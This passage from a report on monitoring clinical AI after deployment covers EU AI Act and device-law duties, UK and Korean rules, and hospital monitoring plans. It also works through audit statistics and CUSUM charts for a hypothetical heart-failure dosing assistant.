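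The guidance mostly reduces paperwork for manufacturers. The AI Act and the device rules apply together, but a manufacturer can keep one technical file and build the AI Act's requirements into its existing quality system. The device rules determine the assessment procedure. The MDCG justifies adding the AI Act by noting that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

### Which duties apply now, and which in 2028

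The AI Act's duties for high-risk products were due to begin on 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I, which include the MDR. The August 2028 date therefore applies to the heart-failure assistant.

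The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Articles 72 (post-market monitoring) and 73 (serious incidents) are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since August 2026. However, they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that makes a medical device high-risk does not apply until 2028. Articles 72 and 73 are therefore best read as having no effect on medical devices before then, although this is not explicit in the text.

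| Duty | Who carries it | Applies to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, incident and trend reports (MDR, Articles 83 to 88) | Manufacturer | Now |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI (AI Act, Article 4) | Manufacturer and hospital | Now |
| Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Foundation model developer | Now, with time until August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
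| Logging and design for human oversight (Articles 12 and 14) | Manufacturer | From 2 August 2028 |
| Oversight, monitoring and keeping logs (Article 26) | Hospital | From 2 August 2028 |
| Post-market monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Manufacturer | In practice, from 2 August 2028 |

The duty on foundation model developers makes compulsory some of what FDA proposes to collect through a voluntary file.

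Under a further concession, a manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Manufacturers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 regardless. The concession makes sense for a scanner, but it rewards suppliers of assistants built on someone else's foundation model for launching early and then describing every later change as minor. Replacing the foundation model ought to count as a significant change, but the Omnibus contains no such rule.

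The duties could also be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already protects people equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including the rules on logging and the design of human oversight, but not Article 26, which contains the hospital's duties. The MDR has no real counterpart to the articles on logging and automation bias, so the case for waiving them looks weak.

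In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, a revision of the device rules, COM(2025) 1023, that would make them the primary framework for AI in medical devices, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. The proposal would move the MDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply directly to Section B products, and none of them concern logs, oversight or hospitals. The Commission would have to write equivalent requirements into device law. The European Union made the same move for machinery in the Omnibus, with replacement rules due by August 2028, but left medical devices in Section A. As of mid-2026, Parliament and the member states had not adopted the December proposal, so manufacturers have to prepare for August 2028 under rules that may no longer apply by then.

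### Who must keep the trace

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives three purposes for the logs: to identify when the system presents a risk or has substantially changed, to support the manufacturer's post-market monitoring, and to help the hospital monitor the system in use.

Article 12 does not settle whether a tool call is an "event". A manufacturer might log one event per case, recording only that the assistant received a patient's identifier and produced a draft, and claim to have complied. That would give 400 entries a week instead of 4,800. But the first purpose of logging under Article 12 is to identify risks, and a log that contains only the draft cannot help anyone notice that the dose was based on last month's weight. This is a good argument that the log has to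 include each call and its result, but a manufacturer could dispute it until a standard or a court decides.

The manufacturer must keep the logs it controls, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, and the hospital must keep those it controls. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to keep its logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For the assistant, six months of logs would cover about 10,400 runs and 125,000 tool calls.

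If the supplier runs the assistant on its own servers, the supplier is responsible for keeping most of the trace. The hospital might hold only the draft and its own record system's list of searches. The foundation model's developer may hold the exact text of the model's inputs and outputs, but neither logging duty covers a company that only supplies a component. Someone investigating a wrong dose could then need records from three organisations with different deletion schedules.

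From August 2028, Article 25 requires the manufacturer to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service within the system, covering the information and technical access that the manufacturer needs to comply. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, even if those are free and open-source. The Omnibus makes breaches punishable by fines. The agreement could require the foundation model's developer to keep its part of the trace for as long as the manufacturer keeps the rest. The assistant calls the hospital's own dosing protocol as a tool, so the hospital may be both the deployer and a supplier to the manufacturer.

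Six months is also short, because clinicians adjust heart-failure treatment over months and a patient may complain or sue years later. A hospital would do better to keep the traces for signed orders as long as it keeps the orders, if data protection law allows.

### Who must oversee a run of 12 steps

The Act divides oversight between design and staffing. The manufacturer must build a system that people can oversee effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the system must enable overseers to do, including understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. For automation bias, it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the problem. A manufacturer could probably meet that requirement with a page of training material, even if doctors caught no more wrong doses as a result.

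The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The doctor who signs the draft is the obvious choice, but somebody else has to monitor all 400 drafts a week and have the authority to switch the assistant off, because each doctor sees only one patient at a time. If a redesigned note hides the patient's weight in 30 drafts and six doctors sign five each, every one of them may assume the problem is limited to a few records. The Act permits the hospital to appoint this additional person but does not require it.

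Article 14 is clearest for a system that produces one output for a person to accept or reject. The assistant's output could be only the draft order, or it could include every intermediate finding and conclusion. On the narrow reading, buttons to approve, edit and reject would be enough, even if the doctor could override the dose but had no way to see that a search had returned no results. On the broad reading, the doctor would need to be able to interpret and override each of 12 intermediate results, and few clinics have time for that.

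A reading between the narrow and broad ones seems best. Oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context, and overseers must be able to detect anomalies. For a diuretic, that should mean showing them the few values that the dose depends on, with their dates, and any step that failed. This is an interpretation, though, and a manufacturer that prefers the narrow reading can cite the word "output" in support.

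Pressing the stop button before the assistant finishes leaves the record unchanged, because the assistant writes to it only at the end. But if a later version cancelled the old prescription before writing the new one, a doctor who stopped it between those two steps would leave the patient with no diuretic. Using the example of a surgical robot, the MDCG warns that a highly autonomous device should not let people intervene at a critical moment if that would put the patient at risk. An agent that changes prescriptions likewise needs points at which it can stop safely, and a way to restore the old order if it fails between those points.

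The European Union's Omnibus mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes that define which kinds of AI a notified body may assess. Agentic AI falls under the code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. It is unclear which code applies to the assistant, because it is also a generative system and those have their own code.

### Monitoring and incidents under the AI Act

Article 26 also requires the hospital to monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions and to pass relevant information back to the manufacturer. If the hospital has reason to think that the assistant presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the supplier and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. American device rules place no such general duty on hospitals. The European duty is demanding because the hospital already knows that 2% of drafts contain a serious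 error. To apply it sensibly, the hospital has to decide in advance what rate or kind of error would be unacceptable, and how the clinic would manage 400 cases a week without the assistant.

Under Article 72, the manufacturer must collect and analyse performance data and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It can build this monitoring into its MDR surveillance plan. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

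For agents, the most useful part of Article 72 is the requirement to analyse, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems. The kidney-function calculator is ordinary software, so the article's wording alone would not cover it. Recital 155, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the analysis to "other devices and software". A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the law, so a manufacturer would be unwise to leave the calculator out of its monitoring, especially since a faulty kidney-function result can lead to a harmful dose.

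The AI Act's incident reporting rules are much narrower for medical devices than for other high-risk AI. Providers must generally report a death within 10 days, and serious harm to health or another serious incident within 15. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, medical device manufacturers have to report only breaches of law that protects fundamental rights. They report deaths and injuries under the MDR, so they don't have to report the same injury twice. If the assistant systematically drafted doses that were too low for women, the manufacturer might have to report the discrimination under the AI Act and the patients' injuries under the MDR.

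The exemption may not extend to hospitals. Article 26 requires a deployer that has identified a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It has no exception for medical devices. Under draft guidance from September 2025, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Under the literal text, a hospital might have to report the dialysis case to the authorities under the AI Act even though the manufacturer would not. Until the Commission clarifies this, a 24-hour internal deadline for telling the manufacturer is prudent, and it is better for patients than the 10 work days that American hospitals have.

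### Great Britain's surveillance law

*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* came into force on 16 June 2025, six months after the government made them on 16 December 2024 (UK Parliament, 2024). Some sources give a different start date, but this one follows from the legislation. The rules cover devices that manufacturers put on the market or into service in England, Wales and Scotland from 16 June 2025. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

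The UK rules closely resemble the MDR. A manufacturer must have a surveillance system and plan, report serious incidents within the same limits of 15, 10 and 2 days, and report trends. Serious incidents again include events that might have led to death or serious harm. The plan must contain threshold values and a statistical method for recognising a significant increase in incidents. If the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, asks for the plan, the manufacturer must provide it within three working days. The MHRA (2025) expects the changes to make incidents and trends easier to trace and to let it act faster.

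One of the British rules that fit AI products awkwardly concerns fixes, such as Duke's instruction to Scout to copy medication details word for word. Such a change would be a *field safety corrective action* if a manufacturer made it to a device on sale in Britain to reduce the risk of a serious incident. The manufacturer would have to assess the risk of the change and send the regulator a report and a draft of its notice to users, normally before making the change. If the fix is urgent, the manufacturer can make it first and file the paperwork afterwards. These steps slow down a change that a programmer could make in an afternoon, but they also mean that every hospital using the product learns about the fault.

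The other rule prohibits the manufacturer from altering the device while investigating a serious incident in a way that could obscure the cause, unless it tells the regulator first. The AI Act has a similar provision. But a manufacturer that rents its foundation model cannot always keep the device unchanged, because the developer may update or withdraw the model during the investigation. The contract should therefore require the developer to keep the old version available for a fixed period.

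### What British hospitals must do

The United Kingdom has no AI Act, so British hospitals' duties come from health service standards and other areas of law. In England the main standard is DCB0160, which covers the deployment and use of health IT. It requires the organisation to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, and make a written case that the system is safe enough to use. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. DCB0160 applies whether or not the software is a medical device, so it would cover a search tool like Scout as well as the heart-failure assistant.

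One entry in the assistant's hazard log might be "draft uses an out-of-date weight". The safety officer would record the possible harm, its cause, the control (say, a warning when a weight is more than seven days old) and the remaining risk, then review the entry after an incident or an update. For an agent, a hazard log works better than a rule about outputs because a hazard can arise at any of the 12 steps, but the log covers only hazards that someone has thought of.

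Imaging departments have a further duty. Since 1 October 2024, amended radiation regulations have required them to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, lists the five required items:

- the software company;
- the brand name;
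- the current version;
- the year of the original installation;
- the year in which the current version was installed for clinical use.

The assistant belongs in the inventory because it reads chest X-rays. However, the inventory would be of limited help after an incident because it requires only the year, not the exact date an investigator would want, and the product's version but not the foundation model's. A hospital can easily add columns for the exact date and the foundation model's version.

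The College also advises departments to report adverse incidents to the MHRA independently of the vendor, including events that almost caused an injury. A department that followed this advice would report the corrected diuretic dose even if the supplier did not. However, the guidance excludes large language models, so a radiology department could use it to monitor how the assistant reads the X-ray but would need other guidance for the searches and the dose.

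The MHRA has not yet written rules specifically for generative AI. It runs AI Airlock, a programme in which it works through regulatory problems with a few real products, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. In October 2026, MHRA and FDA officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. For now, the assistant's supplier has to follow the general device rules.

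### South Korea's approval guidelines

In January 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety issued guidelines on approving generative AI as medical devices, covering large language models and multimodal models. A Korean manufacturer can therefore start from a document about its own kind of technology, whereas the EU and Britain regulate such products under rules for all devices or all high-risk AI. The heart-failure assistant would be the sort of product the Korean guidelines address.

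The Korean guidelines mainly cover what a manufacturer must show before sale. The assistant's supplier could use them to work out how to document and test a model that writes free text. European law largely leaves those methods to standards still in preparation. The guidelines are less useful to a hospital that needs to know who keeps the trace or who may stop a run. The AI Act is more useful on those questions, despite its uncertain wording and 2028 start.

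## The monitoring plan and the audit of outputs

None of these rules specifies how many draft orders a hospital should review each week, or how many bad ones should cause concern. The hospital has to set both numbers in its own monitoring plan, and should do so before launch, because people easily explain away bad results once a clinic depends on the tool.

### What goes into a plan

Every measure in the plan needs an owner, a review schedule, a limit, and an action to take when the measure crosses that limit. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes plans of this kind at Stanford Health Care, whose framework starts from the obligation to act when a system does not work as intended. The hospital can stop collecting a measure if no value of it would change what anyone does.

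Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend two owners for each tool, one who knows the clinical work it affects and one who knows the tool itself. A hospital that buys its software still needs an owner who knows the tool, and some health systems appoint a member of the IT staff. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes organisations that share the job among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Sharing makes sense for the tool as a whole, but each line of the plan should name one person responsible for it, and someone has to take over when that person changes jobs.

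Part of a plan for the heart-failure assistant might look like this. The limits are assumptions for illustration.

| Measure | Owner | Read | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool calls | Record-system engineer | Daily | More than 20 in about 960 calls | Find the failing source and hold the drafts that used it |
| Drafts that doctors rewrite before signing | Heart-failure nurse lead | Weekly | Above 15% or below 3% | Read 20 recent drafts with the doctors who signed them |
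| Serious errors in a random sample of 50 drafts | Lead cardiologist | Weekly | A cumulative chart crosses its limit | Two cardiologists reread the errors within two days and decide whether to suspend drafting |
| Disagreement between the assistant and the radiologist's report | Radiologist | Quarterly | A rise from 3% to 8% | An expert panel reviews the films in dispute |
| Kidney injury or admission within 30 days | Quality manager | Monthly | A preset margin above last year's rate | Review the cases and their traces |

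The rewrite rate has a lower limit as well as an upper one because a very low rate may mean that doctors have stopped reading the drafts. The suspension in the third row also needs a substitute workflow, which Joyce and colleagues ask for so that taking a tool offline does not disrupt care.

A hospital can think of far more measures than it has the resources to track. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes a panel that rated each candidate measure and kept those scoring at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. Feasibility deserves that weight because a measure can't protect patients if nobody reviews it.

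A model can also score well on a measure and still work poorly in practice. IHI gives the example of a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Its area under the curve, a standard score for how well a model ranks patients from low to high risk, passed the usual threshold. An oversight committee then checked the model's flags and found that most were wrong. Staff who get ten alerts and see only one or two readmissions soon ignore the alerts.

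Published alert limits need the same scrutiny. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests an alert when accuracy differs between patient groups by more than 10%. The assistant makes serious errors in 2% of its drafts. If that rate rose to 10% for women and stayed the same for men, women would face five times the risk, but the alert would not trigger because accuracy would differ by only 8 percentage points.

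### Stanford's headings and the College's

Stanford groups its measures under system integrity, performance and impact, while the Royal College of Radiologists uses people, process and product. These categories only partly overlap, and Stanford's deployed systems illustrate where they coincide and where they differ.

*System integrity* concerns whether the software runs and whether changes to other hospital computer systems have disrupted it. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, Stanford's in-house platform for using language models on patient records. It runs seven fixed tasks, called automations, and a chat window. The platform logs response time, the amount of text processed, and error codes for every automated job. Staff also periodically fetch some test patients' records again and compare them with the saved versions.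 This second check is more useful for the heart-failure assistant, because a search of the wrong field for a patient's weight can finish without an error code.

*Performance* means accuracy. One automation looks for patients who may be suited to hospice care, and clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions they gave feedback on. The figure was 77.9% for another, which looks for surgical patients who might benefit from shared care with a medical team. A third screens for infections after surgery, and its target is only 10% because Stanford designed it to catch nearly every infection, even if that meant many false alarms. A figure of 81% for this automation might mean that it was flagging too few patients and missing infections.

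All three figures come from patients whom the software flagged. They don't measure how many patients it should have flagged but missed, so a hospice screen could miss half the suitable patients without any change in its 81% figure. A hospital needs to review a sample of unflagged records to estimate how many patients the software misses.

*Impact* is whether the system still does any good. Of the patients a clinician confirmed as suitable for hospice, 20% received a referral to inpatient hospice care. The surgical service saw 50% of its confirmed candidates. Both numbers are hard to judge without the rates from before the tool was introduced, and a family may have good reasons to decline hospice. Stanford has no performance figure for one automation, which finds patients who could move to a less intensive site, because staff launched it before they were collecting feedback consistently.

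The College's *product* heading corresponds to Stanford's performance, and *process* covers much of system integrity, including whether the AI handles every relevant image and returns results promptly. Under *people*, a department checks whether all users work with the AI as its makers intended. Stanford has no real counterpart to this heading. It counts how often staff open and copy summaries, but treats this as evidence of value. The College has no separate heading for impact, though it tells departments to track follow-up scans and referrals.

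For an assistant whose drafts need a signature, the hospital would do best to follow Stanford's scheme, which has the more demanding method, and add the College's heading "people" to its three. That heading is more important than Stanford's because checking the accuracy of drafts doesn't show whether doctors sign the inaccurate ones.

### The pneumothorax audit

The College's worked example is an audit of software that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse. The heart-failure clinic could use the same procedure to audit how its assistant reads fluid on the lungs.

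The audit begins in shadow mode, when the audit team compares the AI's hidden results with the radiologists' reports. In the simple version, the team checks only the films that the AI flagged, to see whether each flag was right. In the fuller version, the team also searches all the reports for mentions of pneumothorax, leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and sends every disagreement to an expert radiologist to decide, a step called *adjudication*.

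Suppose, for illustration, that the team collects 2,000 films.

| | Report mentions pneumothorax | Report does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags the film | 46 | 34, of which the expert confirms 8 |
| AI does not flag it | 7, of which the expert confirms 6 | 1,913 |

The expert reads 41 films instead of 2,000. Adding the cases the expert confirms to the 46 on which both sides agreed gives 60 confirmed cases, and the AI flagged 54 of them. The audit's measures are calculated from these counts.

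| Measure | Meaning | After adjudication | With the report taken as truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real cases that the AI flags | 54 of 60 (90%) | 46 of 53 (87%) |
| Specificity | Share of clear films that it leaves alone | 1,914 of 1,940 (98.7%) | 1,913 of 1,947 (98.3%) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flags that are right | 54 of 80 (67.5%) | 46 of 80 (57.5%) |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged films that are clear | 1,914 of 1,920 (99.7%) | 1,913 of 1,920 (99.6%) |
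| Enhanced detection rate | Share of real cases that the report missed and the AI flagged | 8 of 60 (13%) | No result |

The *enhanced detection rate* estimates how much the hospital would gain from using the AI. Without adjudication, this rate cannot be measured, and the eight cases that the AI caught and the radiologists missed count as the AI's mistakes.

Predictive values also depend on how common the condition is. If the department started seeing half as many pneumothoraces, the positive predictive value would drop from 67.5% to about 51% with no change in the software. An auditor who tracked only that number would mistake the drop for a software fault.

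Once the AI is live, the team repeats the audit. It also checks whether emergency doctors had noted the pneumothorax before the radiologist's report arrived, because an earlier warning would help most when they had not. But the radiologist has now seen the AI's answer, so the report is no longer an independent check. If radiologists and the AI disagree less after launch, the radiologists may be finding more cases, or they may be deferring to the software.

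The College suggests, for example, that a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits could prompt a targeted review of the affected cases, with closer monitoring of every pneumothorax detection until someone finds the cause. Such a rise is stronger evidence of a real change when each audit includes more films. If the true rate had been 5.5% throughout, chance would produce a rise that large about one time in 12 with 100 films in each audit, but less than one time in 500 with 400 films in each.

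The plan must also state the denominator of the percentage. In the example, the 41 disputed films are 2% of all films but 47% of those on which either the AI or the radiologist found a pneumothorax. If the rate rises, the AI may be flagging more harmless shadows, or a new group of trainees may be missing more pneumothoraces, and reviewers cannot tell which from the rate alone.

### When the right answer is uncertain or late

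The College prefers to judge the AI against pathology or the patient's final outcome, but accepts a radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as a substitute. Reports already exist, so using them takes little extra work, but radiologists miss things, and a keyword search can misclassify what they wrote.

Adjudication corrects only part of this, because nobody rereads the 1,913 films that both the AI and the radiologist called clear. If they missed a pneumothorax in 1 in 200 of those films, there would be about 10 more real cases, and the AI's true sensitivity would be 77%, not 90%. At that rate, rereading a random 200 of them would find one missed case on average. This is slow, but it is the only part of the audit that can find errors the AI and the radiologist share.

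The College accepts that a department may skip full adjudication when tracking change over time, if it uses the same method each time. This is reasonable as long as the radiologists' habits also stay the same.

The effects of a diuretic dose often take time to appear. Kidney injury may not show in a blood test for a week or two, and a readmission may come a month later. By the time 30-day outcomes arrive, the assistant will have drafted about 1,700 more orders. The clinic can judge each draft soon after it appears, using only what the record contained at that moment, and check the outcomes later. The judgment and the outcome will sometimes disagree, because a patient can do badly after a sensible dose. The College also suggests tracking faster substitutes for outcomes between audits, such as how long results take and how often the AI flags something.

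Free text has no single right answer, so Stanford splits each summary from ChatEHR's chat window into separate claims and looks for support for each one in the patient's record. Shah and colleagues applied this method to the 719 summaries in a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025. The summaries had an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. A separate AI model did the checking, which has its own problems.

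The method works well for finding invented facts, but it misses omissions. A summary that leaves out a severe drug allergy can pass because the omission is not an unsupported claim. Auditors therefore need a list of what a safe summary must include. They should also grade errors by possible harm, because reporting the wrong potassium level matters more than naming the wrong author of a note. Stanford's checker does this on a scale from none to death.

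User ratings cannot replace this work, because doctors cannot report mistakes they have not noticed. About 5% of ChatEHR's users rate its answers, and two-thirds of the ratings are positive.

One cardiologist may prefer that the assistant order 60 mg of furosemide and another 80 mg, and both may be right, so the reviewers should agree beforehand on which drafts count as serious errors. Even then, their own mistakes distort the count substantially when errors are rare. If 8 of the 400 drafts contain serious errors, a reviewer who catches 90% of those and wrongly fails 2% of the good drafts would report about 15. A second cardiologist should look at every draft that the first one fails.

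### How many drafts to read

Rereading all 400 drafts at ten minutes each would take 67 hours a week. The clinic can more plausibly reread 50, which would take a little over eight hours.

If the true error rate is 2%, a random sample of 50 contains no serious error in 36% of weeks. If the rate has doubled to 4%, the sample is still clean in 13% of weeks. A clean week is weak reassurance, because it is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. (These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see.)

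The clinic could investigate whenever a week's sample contains three or more errors. It would then notice a doubling of the error rate after about three weeks on average, but would also raise a false alarm about once every 13 weeks. Requiring four errors would make false alarms rare but detection slow.

Pooling several weeks of samples gives a steadier estimate of the error rate. Four weeks supply 200 drafts, in which a clinic would expect 4 errors at the usual rate and 8 if the rate doubled. But a fault that starts on the first Monday can run for a month before anyone adds up the results, so the clinic should still check each week's count. An error rate of 20%, for example, would almost certainly be obvious in the first week's sample.

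A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, uses each draft as it comes. Surgeons' departments have long used such charts to watch for a change in results. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula for outcomes that either happen or do not. The clinic chooses an acceptable rate, here 2%, and a rate it wants to detect, here 4%. It then keeps a running score, as follows:

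- for a serious error, add the logarithm of 0.04/0.02, which is 0.693;
- for a sound draft, add the logarithm of 0.96/0.98, which is −0.021;
- if the score falls below zero, set it back to zero;
- if the score exceeds the limit, investigate.

About 34 error-free drafts offset one error, so the score stays low unless errors cluster. With a limit of 2.8 and a score starting from zero, five errors in 37 consecutive drafts would trigger the alarm.

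| Rule, with 50 random drafts a week | False alarms at a 2% error rate | Average time to notice a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more errors in a week | Every 13 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Four or more errors in a week | Every 56 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Eight or more errors in four pooled weeks | Every 81 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Cumulative chart with a limit of 2.8 | About once a year | 5 weeks |

The chart signals about two weeks sooner than the four-error rule, with a similar number of false alarms. This helps, but in the five weeks before the chart signals, the assistant would still make about 80 serious errors, and the reviewers would have seen about 10 of them.

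The chart also depends on knowing the normal rate. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, built charts to track newborn babies in poor condition five minutes after birth, using records from 2001 to 2004 to set the baseline for 2005. A new AI product has no such history. If the assistant's normal rate were 3%, a chart set for 2% would raise an alarm roughly every 12 weeks, and staff would learn to ignore it. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* sensibly recommends statistical help in choosing and running such charts, but many clinics cannot get that help.

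*Sampling by risk* finds more errors for the same effort. Suppose that 100 of the week's 400 cases involve falling kidney function or a large change of dose, and that these contain six of the eight errors. If reviewers read 40 of those cases and 10 of the others, they will find no errors in 8% of weeks, compared with 36% for a purely random sample. Kellogg and colleagues propose a related approach in which software screens the outputs and people review the cases it flags.

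But reviewers would find errors in about 5% of the cases they read, and would have to weight the two groups to recover the overall error rate of 2%. Each low-risk case reviewed would represent 30 cases, so a single error among the ten reviewed would add 7.5 percentage points to the week's estimate. Risk sampling also concentrates review where people already expect errors. If a redesigned note template caused eight extra errors a week among the low-risk patients, ten randomly chosen cases from that group would contain no errors in 71% of weeks.

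The clinic should probably choose most of its 50 drafts at random and run the chart on those alone, because only the random sample can reveal a fault nobody has thought of. Any spare hours can then go to the risky cases.

### How much monitoring hospitals do

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks call for monitoring, but there is much less evidence from practice. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched the peer-reviewed literature up to February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after development and found 18. Only some concerned live systems, mostly in radiology and in wealthy countries. A companion review by the same team, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), covered 25 earlier reviews and found little standardisation of the limits that should trigger action. Both reviews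 exclude most of what hospitals publish on their own websites or as preprints, so they understate how much monitoring takes place. They are better evidence of how little research has shown about which monitoring methods work.

Surveys are more encouraging. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. According to Healthcare Dive, 79% of those hospitals evaluated or monitored it after launch, but a hospital counts towards that figure even if it checked only one model once. ASTP found that fewer hospitals evaluated or monitored all or most of their models. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study of people who do this work, found that most institutions relied on ad hoc methods. A senior informatics doctor at a large academic centre recalled that five years earlier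 "we weren’t monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was a yearly check.

Manufacturers have not filled the gap. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after release. The government's figures cover predictive models, but by 2025 more American hospitals used generative AI (77%) than predictive AI (69%), according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. IHI says good practice for monitoring generative tools is still developing.

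Some hospitals are trying to automate monitoring. At Leeds in England, radiologists regularly compared their readings with those of AI products, while a monitoring service displayed its measurements within 20 seconds of each result. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* reports that the pilot found more uncritical acceptance of AI at one site than elsewhere. The chief executive of the company that sells the service wrote the account, and it gives no error rates, so it shows that such monitoring is feasible but not that it protects patients.

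Cost is the main obstacle. In Scientific American, Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, asked, "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?" Computing is a small part of the cost. ChatEHR's chat window costs about $1,500 a month in model fees, but Stanford also has engineers, data scientists and clinical staff working in its IT department. A hospital without such staff can buy the same model but may be unable to tell whether it works.

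Smaller hospitals already lag in using predictive AI. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* reports that 86% of hospitals in larger systems used it in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals and 50% of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote. The association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) notes that many rural hospitals lack the patient volume, expertise and money to maintain AI models over time.

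Money alone would not give a small clinic enough patients to detect a rise in errors quickly. The cumulative chart needs about 260 cases to signal a doubling of the error rate, so a rural clinic that used the heart-failure assistant for 20 cases a week would wait about 13 weeks, even if its doctors reread every draft. Thirteen such clinics could detect the change in one week by pooling their results, if they shared a definition of a serious error and used the same version of the product. Joyce and colleagues point to a working model in the American College of Radiology's national data registry, which automatically collects results for certain AI tools from many hospitals and reports back to each one.

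## Monitoring images, text and records together

The heart-failure clinic's audit would take about five weeks to reveal that serious errors had doubled. Monitoring inputs can give an earlier warning, because the hospital can count missing weights or unusual X-rays on the day the data arrive, without a reference standard. These counts can show that something has changed, but not that any dose was wrong.

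### Faults in one input

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a commercial AI tool for breast screening whose recall rate (the share of women it would call back for more tests) tripled after a routine software upgrade to the mammography system. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, so the tool's fixed threshold no longer suited them. Setting a new threshold for the upgraded software brought the rate back down.

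*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Google's mammography AI. In past images, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same maker. The team then ran it silently on 9,266 live cases at 12 London sites. In about the first two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team raised the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

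The area under the curve stayed at 0.98 throughout. It depends only on how patients are ranked, so it does not change if every score rises by the same amount, even though more patients cross the threshold. A hospital that tracked only this measure would have missed the fault. The recall rate revealed it within weeks, but the initial 3,678 cases probably included only about 30 cancers, too few to estimate precisely how many the AI missed. The human readers' rate is a useful control because a real rise in suspicious mammograms should raise both their rate and the AI's.

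Tables and notes go wrong in other ways. Mixing up units can badly distort a creatinine result, which measures kidney function, because the number is about 88 times larger in micromoles per litre than in milligrams per decilitre. If the hospital replaces a medicine code, a search for the old one returns nothing, and the patient appears not to take the drug. A blank may mean that nobody did the test or that another clinic did it. Some software fills the blank with an average value, which makes an incomplete record look complete. New note templates can move a patient's weight to a place the AI system doesn't read, or copy last month's weight into today's note.

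### Faults that appear only in combination

Inputs that are each valid can still be wrong to use together. The heart-failure assistant might combine today's kidney result with an X-ray from before the patient's last admission, or one patient's notes with another's X-ray. The inputs may also disagree, as when the note records clear lungs and the X-ray shows fluid. The assistant may also take its answer from the note without really using the X-ray, which is hard to notice as long as the two agree.

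The checks for these faults range from simple rules that apply to a single case and can stop a draft, to statistical checks that cover the whole service and can only prompt staff to investigate.

### Eligibility

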